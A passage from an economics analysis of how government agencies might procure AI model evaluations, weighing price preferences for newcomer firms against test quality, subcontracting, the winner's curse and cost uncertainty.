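In the auction models, every bidder supplies the same thing and only their costs differ. AI evaluators differ mostly in quality, and an agency may not discover that a test is weak until a model that passed it turns out to be dangerous. A bidder's costs may be low because it is efficient or because it writes easy questions. In the example above, the preference saved $15,000 on a contract of more than $1 million, which would be too little to justify even a slightly worse test. Price counted for only 20% of the marks in the British contract of 2025, so a price preference would have had little influence on who won.

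The agency could give newcomers extra quality marks, but then it would knowingly risk buying a worse test. A safer option is to ask all bidders to write sample questions on a topic the existing test does not cover, and have the scorers mark them without knowing who wrote them. This would measure skill more directly than a list of past contracts does, though it would not completely hide a firm's experience.

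The buyer must also know roughly what the work could cost each type of firm. Agencies have bought few AI evaluations, and the tests differ so much that past prices are a weak guide. An agency that guesses wrong could favour the cheaper firm, as in the simulation where costs rose by 9.6%.

In theory, a preference is useful when few firms bid, but having few bidders also makes it fragile. If the handicap leads Calder not to bid, Rusk may be the only firm left and can then raise its price. McAfee and McMillan also assume that the winner cannot pass the whole job to a losing bidder. AI evaluators often subcontract to each other, so Rusk could win with the preference and then hire Calder to do most of the work. To prevent this, the agency would have to limit subcontracting, but that would make it harder for newcomers to find experienced partners.

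In these models each firm knows its own cost, and the buyer can't infer one firm's cost from another's. Evaluators, however, share much of their uncertainty, because none of them knows how soon the questions will be too easy for new models, though the incumbent can usually guess better. A newcomer that wins may therefore be the bidder that most underestimated the cost of the job. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Greenstein mentioned it as a risk for new suppliers who had to estimate the cost of converting an agency's programs. If Rusk wins at too low a price, it may ask for more money or do less thorough work. Disclosure and planning assumptions reduce this risk, but a price preference increases it by letting Rusk win more often.

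Laffont and Tirole assume that the buyer sees its supplier's total costs, which an agency on a fixed-price contract normally does not. The agency can avoid needing this information by paying separately for questions and instructions, but only if it can judge what it receives. It can easily count 300 questions, but it would need its own specialists, or a competitor of the firm that wrote them, to tell whether they are good.
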